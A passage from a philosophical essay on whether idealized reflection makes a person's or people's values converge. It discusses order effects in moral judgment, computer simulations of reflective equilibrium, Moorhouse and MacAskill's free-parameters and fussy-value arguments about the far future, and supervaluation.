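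If Greenie has one ideal self who can appreciate all these lives, that self finds them equally attractive and can't tell her which to choose. If no single perspective can take them all in, she has several ideal selves, each with its own view of what would be best for her. The marine biologist and the conservationist would probably get on, but the eco-terrorist would despise the conservationist's comfort and small contribution, and the conservationist would be horrified by the eco-terrorist's violence. Although both started with Greenie's desires, each would regard the other as a betrayal of them.

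These two possibilities have different consequences for judging a drifted future. A single ideal self might find a carefully managed wilderness and a planet emptied of people equally good. Several ideal selves might firmly disagree about which world is better. Greenie couldn't settle the question in either case, but only in the second would some of her ideal selves regard the world they reject as a catastrophe. The order of her early experiences could determine which of those selves she became. She might come to see sabotage as childish after a year on a research ship, or research as an excuse for doing nothing after a year among saboteurs.

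The example is more persuasive as a possibility than as a prediction. Horne supposes that the violent life would satisfy Greenie's desires as well as the peaceful lives would. If she cares deeply about strangers, or couldn't maintain friendships under the strain of secrecy, fuller information might rule out terrorism on every route. It is an empirical question how often real people's desires leave room for such extreme alternatives. On the other hand, Horne initially assumes that every ideal self keeps all of Greenie's original desires. Dropping that assumption would allow even more ideal selves, such as a banker who gives up her health to protect forests much more successfully.

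Horne objects to breaking the tie by choosing the most elegant or coherent ideal self, because if elegance and coherence are part of what makes a self ideal, all the ideal selves already have them, and if they aren't, the subjectivist is bringing in a value from outside. Choosing the self most similar to the actual Greenie seems to fit subjectivism better, since the point is to find out what *she* values. But similarity could be measured by the number of desires kept, by their strength or by how long she has had them, and these measures can give different answers. In Ines's case, counting the claims she kept would produce a tie. Horne also denies that the most similar self has more authority, because every ideal self is Greenie with full information and without errors. Horne instead lets the actual person choose among her ideal selves.

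### Order effects in philosophers' judgments

Experiments suggest that order affects even careful thinkers' moral judgments. For *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman asked professional philosophers and other people to judge pairs of moral dilemmas, and varied which dilemma came first. In one pair, a person can save five people from a runaway trolley either by diverting it towards one person or by pushing one person into its path. People who consider the push first are more likely to judge the two actions alike. Philosophers, including specialists in ethics, were no less affected by order than the comparison groups. The order also affected whether philosophers went on to endorse the doctrine of double effect, which treats harm used as a means as worse than harm foreseen as a side effect.

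In *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection* (2015), Schwitzgebel and Cushman tested whether order effects arise because philosophers answer too quickly. They told some participants to take their time and to consider how they would respond to different versions of a case. The order effects persisted, even among philosophers who said they were experts on the issue or already had stable opinions about it.

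This is good evidence that training in philosophy doesn't make people immune to order effects, but it is only weak evidence about ideal reflection. The participants spent minutes on each problem rather than years. Each participant also saw the problems in only one order, so none could compare her answers with those she would have given in the other. A philosopher who could compare them might well have corrected herself. And a shift in how people rate a difficult case doesn't necessarily lead to different values in the end.

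Whether an early difference lasts depends on what later reflection does to it. Suppose two people start with different views and then hear the same fifty arguments, each of which moves them a tenth of the way towards the view it supports. Each argument shrinks the gap between them by a tenth, so after all fifty only about half of one per cent of it remains. But if the first argument led one of them to adopt a principle, and she then used that principle to decide which later arguments to believe, the gap could persist or grow. The finding about double effect suggests how an accident of order could affect someone's principles, but it doesn't show that the effect would survive long reflection. Computer models of reflective equilibrium can follow the process for much longer than an experiment can.

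### Running every order

An idealization procedure could take copies of a person through every possible order and compare the results. Twenty experiences can be arranged in about 2.4 billion billion orders. That is too many to test in practice, but a definition of what she values could still refer to all of them. If every copy reached the same verdict, that verdict wouldn't depend on the order. The comparison might also expose mistakes, such as Marta's double counting of losses, which the copies could then correct.

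Ines still has to turn her copies' remaining disagreements into one answer. She might accept whatever most of them believe, which would include the claim about friendship, since it survives in four of six orders. But suppose she splits her third claim into two: how well off people are depends only on their experiences, and equally happy people have equally good experiences. There are now four claims that can't all be true, and the one about friendship survives in three quarters of the orders because it comes last in only a quarter. If she instead leaves the third claim whole and splits the one about friendship into two parts, both needed to show that the friendless world is worse, that verdict survives in only half of the orders. Only the way she divides her outlook into claims has changed, so the proportion of orders in which a value survives is a poor measure of how firmly she holds it.

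Letting the copies vote raises a similar problem, which Horne considers for Greenie's ideal selves. Suppose that 40 of 100 selves rank sabotage first, marine biology second and banking third. Another 35 rank biology first, banking second and sabotage third, and the other 25 rank banking first, biology second and sabotage third. If each votes for her favourite, sabotage wins with 40 votes, even though 60 of the selves prefer either alternative to it. Under a *Borda count*, which here gives two points for a first place and one for a second, biology wins with 135 points, ahead of banking with 85 and sabotage with 80. The selves could vote on which method to use, but they would need a method for that vote as well.

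*Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* proposes a parliament of versions of one person, developed from different starting times and along different paths, who would vote and trade with one another. The parliament's defenders accept that it may fail to define what is good for her, but think it could still help an AI estimate what she values. They also recognize that somebody has to choose the members. If most possible lives would drive a person mad, choosing members at random could produce what the essay calls "a vote by the mad". A commenter asked why a vote should settle conflicts within one person when people don't accept voting as the final answer to conflicts between different people's interests.

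Ines could instead ask one final copy to read all the reports and decide. That copy would have to read them in some order, though she could reread them until the order stopped affecting her. She would also have to decide how much weight to give each report, and the copies who had learned to value friendship would recommend different weights from those who had stopped caring about it.

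## What simulations of reflective equilibrium show about convergence

In recent years, philosophers have run computer simulations of reasoners much simpler than Ines and counted the equilibria they reach. Each reasoner has a handful of sentences in place of a human outlook. Nobody can run copies of Ines herself to see how often they would end up disagreeing.

A distinction that Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath drew in 2010 helps in interpreting the results. Reflection converges *within* a person if her starting point leads to the same endpoint whatever she chooses along the way. It converges *between* people if their different starting points lead to the same endpoint. Reflection failed to converge between Marta and Paul, and it failed to converge within Marta because where she ended up depended on the order of her two years.

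### A model with exact rules

Informal descriptions of reflective equilibrium are vague about what a person should give up when her judgments and principles clash. Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, supplied rules that a computer can follow. In their model, a topic is a fixed list of sentences together with the valid arguments that link them. An agent's *commitments*, C, are the sentences she accepts. She can't accept both a sentence and its negation, but her commitments may contradict each other in less obvious ways, and she may have no view about some sentences. Her *theory*, T, is a consistent set of principles from the same list. A score measures how good her position is, given the commitments C0 with which she began:

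Z(C, T | C0) = αA · A(C, T) + αS · S(T) + αF · F(C | C0)

A stands for *account*, the fit between her commitments and what follows from her theory. It falls when the theory contradicts or fails to imply a commitment, and falls slightly when the theory implies something she hasn't accepted. S stands for *systematicity*, which is high when a few principles imply a lot. F stands for *faithfulness*, which falls when she drops or reverses an initial commitment but not when she adds new ones. Each has a maximum of 1, and their weights (αA, αS and αF) add up to 1.

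The agent begins by choosing the theory that scores best with her current commitments. Holding that theory fixed, she then chooses the commitments that score best with it. She alternates between these steps until neither changes anything, breaking ties at random. She always stops, because there are finitely many positions and her score never falls. But she may stop short of the best position, since she never revises her theory and her commitments at the same time. Beisbart and colleagues call a position a *full* equilibrium only if no other position scores higher and its commitments are exactly what follows from its theory.

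### Four sentences about trolleys

Freivogel (2023), in *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?*, illustrates the model with four sentences:

- s1: A judge must not frame an innocent person, who would then be executed, to save five hostages.
- s2: A bystander may divert a trolley so that it kills one workman instead of five.
- s3: A bystander must not push a man in front of the trolley to save the five.
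- s4: A person must let five die if saving them requires killing someone.

The principle s4 implies that s1 and s3 are true and that s2 is false. The agent initially accepts s1, s2 and s3 and has no view about s4. The weights are 0.55 for account, 0.35 for systematicity and 0.10 for faithfulness.

She looks for a theory first. If she adopts s4 alone, systematicity is 1, but account is only 0.894 because s4 contradicts one of her commitments. If she instead adopts a theory that just lists her three judgments, account rises to 0.994 but systematicity falls to 0.75. Faithfulness is the same for both theories, and without it s4 scores higher, 0.842 to 0.809. She then revises her commitments to match s4, accepting it and deciding that the bystander may not divert the trolley after all, which gives a final score of 0.994.

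She could also have resolved the conflict by keeping her judgment about diverting the trolley and rejecting s4. Account and faithfulness would then be perfect, but her theory would still be a list of three judgments, and the total would be 0.9125. This position loses only because of the weights, and would win if faithfulness counted for more than four times as much as systematicity. With weights of 0.55 for account, 0.05 for systematicity and 0.40 for faithfulness, it wins by 0.9875 to 0.975. Two people could therefore start with the same convictions, know the same arguments and make no mistakes, yet disagree about whether to save the five. The model leaves the choice of weights open, and a subjectivist can't settle that choice by pointing to the success of simple theories in science.

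Even with settled weights, an agent can reach different endpoints. In an example from Beisbart and colleagues, an agent starts with five convictions. One principle implies the first three and contradicts the fourth, while another implies the last three and contradicts the second. The two principles do equally well, so she picks one at random. Her choice leads to one of two full equilibria, which share only her third conviction.

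### Thousands of random outlooks

To find out how common such splits are, Freivogel generated 13,000 random sets of arguments about seven sentences with no particular content, and gave each set two random starting points. Wherever a tie arose, the program followed every branch. Of the 26,000 starting points, 13,621 led to at least one full equilibrium. Freivogel counts only these, because a lack of convergence is most troubling when reflection has gone as well as it can. Of these, 10,440 (77 per cent) led to exactly one. The rest led to two or more with equal scores, even though the weights were fixed and the agents could take every argument into account.

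Convergence between agents was much rarer. In 2,444 pairs, each agent could reach exactly one full equilibrium, and in 648 of these pairs (27 per cent) both agents reached the same one. That is a respectable rate for agents with random initial views, though it would presumably fall if a third agent also had to agree.

Agents who don't reach the same position may still come closer together. Two positions are *compatible* if someone could hold both without contradiction, and the share of compatible pairs rose from 7 per cent at the start to 31 per cent at the end. Some of this increase has little to do with agreement, because a random starting point often contradicts itself, which makes it incompatible with every other position, whereas a full equilibrium is always consistent. Reflection also made 17 per cent of the initially compatible pairs incompatible. In these cases only a clumsy theory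 could cover both agents' commitments, so each agent chose a neater one that conflicted with the other's. Average similarity rose from 0.46 to 0.57, on a scale where 1 means identical views.

Freivogel also tested the old complaint that reflective equilibrium can justify anything. With seven sentences, each of which an agent may accept, reject or have no view about, there are 2,186 possible starting points, not counting the one with no views at all. Freivogel tried all of them with 30 sets of arguments. For a typical set, 870 starting points led to a full equilibrium, but there were only 22 different equilibria among them. Reflection therefore eliminated most combinations of views, but in all 30 sets every sentence belonged to some equilibrium and its negation belonged to another, so no verdict was common to all the equilibria. This happened because the agents could start anywhere, including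 from outlooks that no human has. Taken individually, only 8 of 30,879 starting points led to equilibria that between them included every sentence and its negation.

Other weights gave a similar picture, except that agents converged more when systematicity counted for more:

| Weights for account, systematicity, faithfulness | One start leads to one equilibrium | Two starts lead to the same equilibrium | Compatible pairs, before and after | Typical number of equilibria from all starts |
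|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35, 0.55, 0.10 | 83% | 34% | 18%, 57% | 16 |
| 0.55, 0.35, 0.10 | 77% | 27% | 7%, 31% | 22 |
| 0.46, 0.10, 0.44 | 78% | 15% | 13%, 23% | 55 |

Freivogel's explanation is that a demand for neat theories leaves fewer theories to choose from, and so fewer ways to disagree. But both agents in every pair used the same weights. The trolley example shows that different weights can lead people who agree about everything else to different conclusions, so the figures leave out one likely source of divergence.

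### Meeting cases one at a time

The order in which people meet arguments can't matter much in this model, because an agent compares every possible theory at each step. Her path can vary only when she breaks ties at random. *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium* (Baumgaertner and Lassiter 2023) instead models agents who consider one case at a time, as philosophers do when somebody thinks of a new counterexample.

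Each case in the model consists of answers to five yes-or-no questions. An agent's rule consists of a paradigm case and a tolerance, which is the share of answers that may differ from the paradigm. Some cases come with an intuition that the agent should accept or reject them. If the intuition and the rule conflict, the agent can ignore the intuition, postpone the case, change the paradigm or change the tolerance. Once an agent has classified a case, any later change to its rule must preserve that verdict. A postponed case loses its intuition, so the agent later decides it using whatever rule it has by then. These provisions ensure that every agent eventually reaches an equilibrium.

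A version with four questions shows how agents with the same starting point part ways. Suppose Tomas judges possible futures by whether their people have friendship, art, freedom and competition. His paradigm of a good future has the first three without competition, and he tolerates one difference. He then considers a future with art, freedom and competition but no friendship. It differs from his paradigm in two ways, so his rule rejects it, yet it strikes him as good. His response determines what he will later say about two futures for which he has no intuition:

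| Tomas's response | A future with only freedom | A future with everything except freedom |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore the intuition | Bad | Bad |
| Remove friendship from the paradigm | Good | Bad |
| Add competition to the paradigm | Bad | Good |
| Tolerate two differences | Good | Good |

One conflict is enough to produce every possible combination of verdicts about the two later futures. The method allows all four responses, and each will affect which later cases conflict with his intuitions.

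Baumgaertner and Lassiter simulated groups of ten agents. When the agents had little in common, they reached close to ten different equilibria on average. Groups that shared a starting rule converged much more. Averaged over the other conditions, even their worst result showed more convergence than the best result for groups with different starting rules. Agreement about which features of a case mattered most added only a little. Agents who nearly always changed their tolerance converged more than those who changed their paradigm, because they could reach only four equilibria, one for each level of tolerance. But some of them became so strict that they rejected every case, including their own paradigm.

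The groups came close to full agreement, and sometimes reached it, when their members shared a starting rule, the order of cases, a usual way of responding to conflicts, a ranking of features and the proportion of cases that came with intuitions. Baumgaertner and Lassiter think it very unlikely that real people would share so much. A little randomness in how agents responded could make them diverge even when they saw the cases in the same order.

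More intuitions led to more disagreement, even when all the agents had the same ones. In this model, each intuition might conflict with the rule, which gives agents another choice they can make differently. Baumgaertner and Lassiter tried making the intuitions more orderly, so that agents felt inclined to accept a case only if it had a certain feature. This reduced the number of equilibria when few cases came with intuitions, but not when more than about a tenth did.

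The ban on reopening cases probably exaggerates the divergence between agents. Baumgaertner and Lassiter chose simplifications that make it easier for each agent to reach an equilibrium, and they argue that real people would find convergence harder. That seems right about each person reaching an equilibrium. But revisiting early verdicts might bring different people closer together by undoing some of the differences caused by the order in which they considered the cases, as it might for Ines if she reread her copies' reports.

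Communication also helps groups converge. In *Precedent and rest stop convergence in reflective equilibrium*, Baumgaertner and Lassiter start a group with identical commitments and ask whether its members will find the same rule to cover them. Members who don't know one another's verdicts do this reliably only if chance plays no part, which is an implausible assumption. The alternative is to let them treat one another's verdicts as precedents. Brun, Betz and Beisbart (2025) report in an overview of recent work that groups with denser communication were more likely to settle on the same principle.

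Agreement reached by precedent may not make idealized values any more determinate. If Tomas's group accepts whatever verdict its first speaker gives on the friendless future, its members will agree, but they might have agreed on the opposite verdict had someone else spoken first. Folke Tersman, whose argument Brun and colleagues also discuss, proposes that people consider each other's judgments earlier, and that no one should start from a moral judgment that equally competent people reject. This would make starting points more alike but leave people with fewer judgments to constrain their choice of theory, and Tersman accepts that ties would then be more likely.

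### From seven sentences to human values

The percentages in these studies aren't estimates for human beings. In *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium*, Freivogel and Cacean (2024) compared the original model with three variants over a wide range of weights and starting points. In some variants the agent could change only one sentence at a time, which is closer to how people think. Most endpoints were consistent in every variant, but rather few were full equilibria. Agents who changed one sentence at a time were less likely to find the best position as the number of sentences grew. The results depended so heavily on the set-up that Freivogel and Cacean drew no general conclusion about which variant was best.

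Much can depend on a technical detail of the simulations: how they penalize discrepancies between theory and commitments. The original model squares the discrepancies, so small ones carry very little penalty. If the penalty is simply proportional to the discrepancy, the best positions fall into two groups. The agent's commitments match her theory exactly whenever account has even slightly more weight than faithfulness, and she keeps all her initial commitments whenever faithfulness has slightly more. The choice of penalty therefore affects whether a small change in a person's priorities can alter the kind of equilibrium she reaches, yet it is hard to think of anything in her attitudes that would determine which penalty to use.

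Size is another obstacle. Freivogel and Cacean used at most 18 sentences and found no solid basis for extrapolating to larger numbers. One reconstruction of the philosophical debate about trolleys needs 25 sentences, which allows about 850 billion combinations of views. An outlook on the far future would need many more, and some would involve concepts that nobody has yet. The agents in these models work with a fixed list of sentences. Beisbart and colleagues also treat all of an agent's commitments as equally firm, though most people would give up a view about trolleys long before the view that torture is bad. The framework is also purely deductive, so it can't represent inductive or probabilistic reasoning, as Freivogel (2023) notes in *Virtuously Circular*.

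Some of these simplifications make convergence less likely, and others make it more likely. People share a biology and much of their upbringing, so their starting points are far more alike than random ones, and in Freivogel's simulations agents who started closer together tended to finish closer together. But real people also differ in their standards of reasoning and in the arguments they come across, and they have many more opportunities for ties. Freivogel doubts that real reflection would produce unique endpoints more often than reflection in the model does.

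The models are better evidence about what is possible. They show that reflective equilibrium can leave one person with several equally good endpoints, even when it is defined precisely and carried out without error. Anyone who attributes all such divergence to haste or ignorance has to explain why it also occurs among simulated agents that are never hasty and overlook no argument. The models also count against the view that reflection merely tidies up what a person already believed, since hundreds of starting points led to about two dozen equilibria.

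Freivogel thinks these results favor reflective equilibrium, because he sees no harm in more than one position being justified. Beisbart and Brun (2024), in *Is there a defensible conception of reflective equilibrium?*, likewise treat reflective equilibrium as an account of how beliefs become justified. Two detectives can be justified in suspecting different people even though there is a fact about who committed the crime. An idealizing subjectivist can't say the same about two equilibria that rank a pair of futures differently, because on that view there is no further fact about which ranking is correct.

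A similarity score doesn't measure how much a disagreement matters. Freivogel's measure counts every sentence equally, so two people who agree about six sentences and contradict each other about the seventh score 0.86 out of 1. If the seventh sentence says that only conscious beings matter, they could disagree about almost every future in which most of our descendants are not conscious.

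## How small differences in values become large disagreements about the far future

Two neighbours who disagree about whether only conscious beings matter could live side by side for fifty years without finding out, because both want clean water and both vote for the new hospital. But they would want very different things built in an empty galaxy.

In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and the philosopher William MacAskill argue that many differences in values are like this. Forethought is a research organisation that studies how advanced AI could change the long-run future. Moorhouse and MacAskill ask whether the people who control that future would come to agree about what makes it good and then try to bring it about. Their argument is mostly about different people, but much of it also applies to one person whose reflection could end in several places.

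### Agreement about means

People with very different outlooks agree that health, wealth and autonomy are good. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that these things are useful for almost any goal. A hedonist thinks wellbeing consists of pleasant experiences, while a preference theorist thinks it consists of getting what one wants. Both would cure malaria, although neither thinks health is good in itself.

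Hedonists and preference theorists recommend different futures once disease and poverty are gone and people can design lives for one specific purpose. The most pleasant life possible might be an unbroken state of bliss in which a person hardly wants anything. A preference theorist could see little value in that life, and might even think it worse than an ordinary one.

Suppose that two of Ines's copies finish reflecting, one as a hedonist and the other as a preference theorist, and each considers how to spend a budget. By both copies' standards, each of the first 10 units spent on health produces 2 points of value, and further spending on health produces none. Each unit spent on bliss produces 1 point by the hedonist's standard and none by the preference theorist's. Each unit spent on satisfying preferences produces 1 point by the preference theorist's standard and none by the hedonist's.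 With a budget of 10 units, both copies would spend everything on health and score the result at 20. With 1,000 units, each would spend 10 on health and 990 on her own favourite good, and would score that world at 1,010. The other copy would score it at 20, about 2 per cent of the best she could have had. Only the budget has changed between the two cases, not the copies' values. The copies might make a deal, but neither would then get her ideal world.

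People may also agree less than they seem to, because people are penalized for holding unusual moral views. The Mormon Church treated polygamy as a defining practice until the US government put the church under intense pressure. In 1890 the church's president announced a revelation against new plural marriages, and most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy. Their disapproval may be sincere, but it is poor evidence of what they would have concluded without the pressure.

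### Ten metres and a hundred miles

People have done very little moral reflection so far, compared with what they might do in the future. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare people to two walkers who set out from the same spot. After 10 metres the walkers are still close together, whichever way they went, but after 100 miles they may be very far apart. If their directions differ by 10 degrees, the gap grows from less than 2 metres to more than 17 miles.

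Reflection may be more like a random walk than a straight line. Moorhouse and MacAskill model it this way in a footnote. In their model, two people who reflected for 10,000 times as long would end up about 100 times as far apart. Future people could also diverge by redesigning their own minds or taking advice from differently trained AI systems.

The comparison assumes that nothing draws the walkers together. If they were in a valley whose slopes kept turning them back, the distance between them would eventually stop growing. Freivogel's simulated agents became somewhat more alike on average, but they began with random views, which left them more room to converge and less room to diverge than humans, who start with much more in common. The walkers illustrate why present agreement is weak evidence of later agreement, but whether something limits how far people's values diverge depends on the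 questions they have to settle through reflection.

### Free parameters

Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that subjectivists in particular should not expect convergence. If people's current preferences set the standard, there is no single standard, since each person cares more about her own hunger than about hunger in general. Idealization might lead everyone to the same values if there were one objectively correct procedure, but someone who became a subjectivist because she doubted objective values has little reason to believe in such a procedure. And if each person reflects in the way she prefers, people will agree only if they all settle a long list of open questions in the same way. Moorhouse and MacAskill call these questions *free parameters*, some of which are in the values themselves and others in the procedure.

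Two classical utilitarians can agree that the best future is the one with the greatest total of happiness minus suffering, yet disagree about what that future contains because the parameters in their values differ. They have to decide which kinds of brain or other physical structure produce the most happiness from a given amount of matter and energy. This question is partly factual, so more science would help. They also have to decide which experiences are best. One might favour something like the calm of deep meditation, and the other something like the excitement of a great discovery. Either might instead choose an experience that no human brain can have.

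The two utilitarians could settle this by measurement if pleasure were a single sensation that came in different amounts. Moorhouse and MacAskill quote the philosopher Derek Parfit, who doubted that it is because he could find no distinctive quality shared by quenching a strong thirst, listening to music, reading a tragedy and knowing that one's child is happy. One reply is that minds are drawn towards all of these experiences, so the best is the one that attracts most strongly. But people value some experiences that don't attract them, such as leaving their comfort zone, and an addict can crave an experience without valuing it. The utilitarians could still agree to measure happiness by attraction, but if one refused, a subjectivist couldn't point to any independent fact about happiness that she had missed.

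People who aren't classical utilitarians must also decide what wellbeing is, whether anything else matters, how to trade one good against another, and whether the ten-billionth happy life adds as much value as the first. The procedure has its own parameters, including how to resolve conflicts between preferences, how far to trust intuitions over simple theories, which arguments to find persuasive, and how far to move from one's original views. Changing just one of these reversed the verdict in the simulated trolley problem.

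Two people who are likely to agree on each question can still be unlikely to agree on all of them. If they had a 90 per cent chance of giving the same answer to each question, independently of the others, they would have a 35 per cent chance of agreeing on all of ten questions and a 12 per cent chance of agreeing on all of twenty. Real answers are not independent. People with similar temperaments tend to agree on many questions at once, which makes full agreement more likely. Moorhouse and MacAskill nevertheless think that shared human preferences are far too imprecise to secure agreement on every question. They compare such agreement to two people picking the same needle out of an astronomically large haystack.

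They therefore doubt the common view that humans would converge with one another while aliens and AI systems reached different conclusions. Anything in the arguments, or in experience itself, that draws minds towards one view should draw very different minds too, and without such a pull, being human won't be enough to produce agreement. This seems right about questions that need an exact answer, such as which of a trillion possible experiences is best. It is less convincing about rough questions. Shared biology could well lead nearly all humans to conclude that agony is bad and friendship is good, even if some aliens disagreed.

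Some readers of the essay replied that they expect to care, after reflection, about other people getting what they want. If so, Ines's hedonist copy would see some value in a world built for the preference theorist. Moorhouse and MacAskill accept that this would help, but warn that both parties may have changed enormously by then. They compare the hope to a six-year-old's certainty that she and a classmate will always be best friends.

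### How exact a good future has to be

In "No Easy Eutopia", an essay in the collection *Better Futures* (MacAskill 2025), Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that most pleasant futures are not nearly as good as the best one. If they were, disagreement about the details would hardly matter. Moorhouse and MacAskill give extinction a value of 0 and give a value of 1 to a best feasible future, which humanity would reach only if things went exceptionally well. They value the futures in between by comparing them with gambles. A future has a value of 0.3 if it is exactly as good as a 30 per cent chance of the best feasible future and a 70 per cent chance of extinction. A future worth more than 0.5 is *mostly great*. A moral view is *fussy* if, on that view, hardly any futures that people would reach without deliberately aiming for the best are mostly great, and *easygoing* if many are.

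A view can be fussy because it multiplies different goods together. Suppose the value of a future is the product of its scores for happiness, freedom, diversity and so on, each between 0 and 1. Scores of 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87 have an average of 0.78, but their product is only 0.02. If five scores are each drawn uniformly at random, only about one future in 65 is at least half as good as a future at the 99.9th percentile.

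A view can also be fussy because of how value grows with resources:

| How value grows | What a mostly great future needs | Kind of view |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion to resources, without limit | Most of the reachable universe, used in almost exactly the best way | Fussy |
| Up to a limit on the value of the whole universe | Much the same | Fussy |
| Up to a low limit on what humanity adds, with separate totals for good and bad | Almost nothing bad anywhere | Fussy |
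| Up to a low limit on what humanity adds, after subtracting bad from good | A large enough surplus of good | Easygoing |

If value grows in proportion to resources, an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve about one part in 20 billion of the value possible, because about 20 billion galaxies are within reach. Putting an upper limit on the value of the whole universe makes little difference. The universe is so large that humanity can change its total value only slightly, and over such a small range the value humanity adds would still be almost proportional to the resources it uses.

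A low limit on humanity's own contribution fits better with common sense, because a solar system of free, healthy and happy people can then count as mostly great even if the other galaxies stay empty. But if we total good and bad separately, with matching limits, a single solar system of misery does as much harm as the happy one does good. A civilization spread across 10²² stars would then fall short of mostly great if it devoted one part in 10²² of its resources to something bad.

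Subtracting the bad from the good first avoids this, but it has a strange consequence. A future with a million galaxies of misery and just enough galaxies of happiness to balance them would be no better than extinction, yet adding one happy solar system would make it mostly great. Moorhouse and MacAskill take this as one reason to reject the only easygoing view in the table, and conclude that the correct view is probably fussy.

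A subjectivist need not accept that conclusion. Someone who loves the idea of the happy solar system might accept a strange verdict about a million galaxies of misery in order to keep it, while someone who cares more about having a principled theory might not. The procedure doesn't settle how much weight to give such verdicts, so one person could have both fussy and easygoing idealized selves. The essay also considers only views that can compare every pair of futures, and its authors think that most people today probably don't have values precise enough to measure in this way.

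### The case for convergence

In his summary of the argument, MacAskill says he was surprised by how many people expect moral views to converge, including some who reject moral realism. These people think even a world under a single ruler would have a good chance of a near-best future, presumably because the ruler would eventually work out what was best.

Much apparent moral disagreement rests on mistakes about facts. Two people may disagree about legalizing euthanasia only because they expect different consequences, and better evidence could end the dispute. Disagreements can also rest on errors in reasoning that people would recognize as soon as someone pointed them out. But new facts can also expose disagreements. Ines's two copies could have campaigned together for hospitals all their lives if they had never learned that endless bliss was technically possible.

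History may offer further evidence of convergence. According to *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence*, Michael Smith argued in 1994 that moral debate has tended to end in agreement, which he took as support for realism. The World Values Survey, which has collected data on people's values around the world since 1981, seems to show a similar convergence. As societies industrialize and grow richer, they tend to move away from tradition and towards self-expression. *Emancipating Sexuality* reports a rise in *emancipative values*, which favour individual freedom over obedience, that continued in the surveys of 2011 to 2014.

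Average support for a value can rise while countries move further apart. Jackson and Medvedev (2024), in *Worldwide divergence of values*, analysed the answers that 406,185 people in 76 countries gave between 1981 and 2022. Countries diverged on 27 of 40 questions, and their spread of views on whether homosexuality is justifiable more than doubled. The share of Australians who considered obedience an important quality in children fell from 39 to 18 per cent, while in Pakistan it rose from 32 to 49 per cent. However, neighbouring countries became more alike, and the sharpest divergences levelled off in the later surveys. These findings make it harder to argue for convergence by extending a historical trend. They don't show that idealized values diverge, because the surveys didn't measure what anyone would believe after ideal reflection.

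Even a clear trend towards agreement might have little to do with better reasoning. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that liberal values may have spread partly by accident, and that authoritarian ones might have spread instead if Germany had won the Second World War. Liberal values may also suit industrial economies, or countries may have conformed for the sake of trade and peace. Much moral progress happened because mistreated people protested, but chickens can't protest, and neither could digital minds designed never to complain.

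Advanced AI could do more than history to improve moral reasoning. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect that each person will be able to run billions of simulated reflections, each covering millions of years, and that AI will eventually reason about ethics better than any human. This should remove much factual and logical error, but it would not by itself fill in the free parameters. Even the error-free agents in Freivogel's simulations often reached different equilibria. People might also ignore the conclusions of such reflection. Someone may suspect that after ages of reflection she could no longer justify favouring her partner over a stranger, and still buy him a birthday present. Such refusals make the future less likely to follow people's idealized values, but they don't change those values.

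If moral realism is true and ideal reasoners can recognize the moral truths, their views should converge, as astronomers' views about the planets did. In *On What Matters* (2011), Parfit defended the claim that people who knew the relevant facts, understood the arguments and were free from distorting influences would have similar beliefs about what matters. He also argued that the best versions of Kantian, contractualist and consequentialist ethics all support the same principles, those whose general acceptance would make things go best. Such agreement on how to act would still leave open which outcomes are best, and the two utilitarians disagree about that.

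Moorhouse and MacAskill accept that moral realism makes shared moral beliefs more likely, but they doubt that people would act on them, because the true morality might seem alien. If moral beliefs always motivate, people who are content with their lives may avoid learning the truth, much as some avoid lectures about giving to charity. If moral beliefs don't always motivate, everyone might accept the truth without changing how they act.

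This is a good reason to doubt that the future will be as good as it could be. But it is no objection to judging a drifted future by moral truth, because a realist's standard applies whether or not anyone follows it. The case is different for idealizing subjectivists, because if ideal reasoners shared every moral belief but still preferred different futures, their idealized values would not have converged.

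### Best futures and acceptable ones

By the preference theorist's standard, the hedonist's world of 1,000 units achieved only 2 per cent of what was possible. But it still scored 20, as much as the best world that either copy could have built with 10 units. Moorhouse similarly argues in the *Better Futures Discussion Thread* that a future worth a hundred-thousandth of the best one could be far better than the present world, and that all its joy and freedom would be real, though it may sound barren. A reader in the same discussion accepts that the best futures are a narrow target, and suggests steadily improving society instead of aiming for one it will probably miss.

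The free-parameters argument therefore applies more strongly to which future is best than to which futures are acceptable. People need exact answers to all the open questions to identify the best future, but they can leave most of them unanswered and still agree that a peaceful world without disease would be better than the present one. Two idealized selves could choose entirely different ideal worlds and still prefer many of the same futures to the present world.

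Such agreement depends on neither self disliking what the other wants. Suppose the preference theorist came to see bliss without desires as slightly bad, at minus 0.1 per unit. The hedonist's world would then score 20 minus 99, or minus 79, for her, and she would prefer an empty universe. At a budget of 10 units this dislike would have made no difference, because nobody would have created any bliss. Real outlooks can conflict this way. Some environmentalists would regard settling other stars as a catastrophe, while people who want as many flourishing lives as possible would regard leaving those stars empty as a terrible waste. It is a further question whether there are futures that every idealization would condemn.

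People can also agree that a future is acceptable but disagree about how much risk is worth taking to get a better one. If the preference theorist merely sees no value in bliss, the hedonist's world is worth about 0.02 on her scale. By her standard, it is worse than a gamble with a 3 per cent chance of her ideal world and a 97 per cent chance of extinction. She might still think it wrong to impose that gamble on everyone else. An easygoing person who valued the hedonist's world at 0.8 would think the gamble far worse than that world.

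## Counting a verdict as settled when every admissible idealization agrees

Both of Marta's idealized selves would refuse the house beside the landfill, so she can know that she should avoid it without choosing between them. The general rule, called *supervaluation*, is that a claim counts as true only if it is true on every admissible way of making it precise.

### From bald men to far futures

In *Vagueness, Truth and Logic* (1975), Fine applied the rule to vague words such as "bald". Yul Brynner is bald and Mick Jagger is not. Herbert, whose hair is thinning, is a borderline case, because the meaning of the word doesn't settle whether it applies to him. People could make the word precise by choosing a maximum number of hairs, and many choices would be admissible. A limit that excluded Brynner would be inadmissible, because it would change the meaning of "bald" instead of sharpening it.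 "Brynner is bald" is true because it is true under every admissible limit, and "Jagger is bald" is false because it is false under every one. "Herbert is bald" is true under some admissible limits and false under others, so it is neither true nor false.

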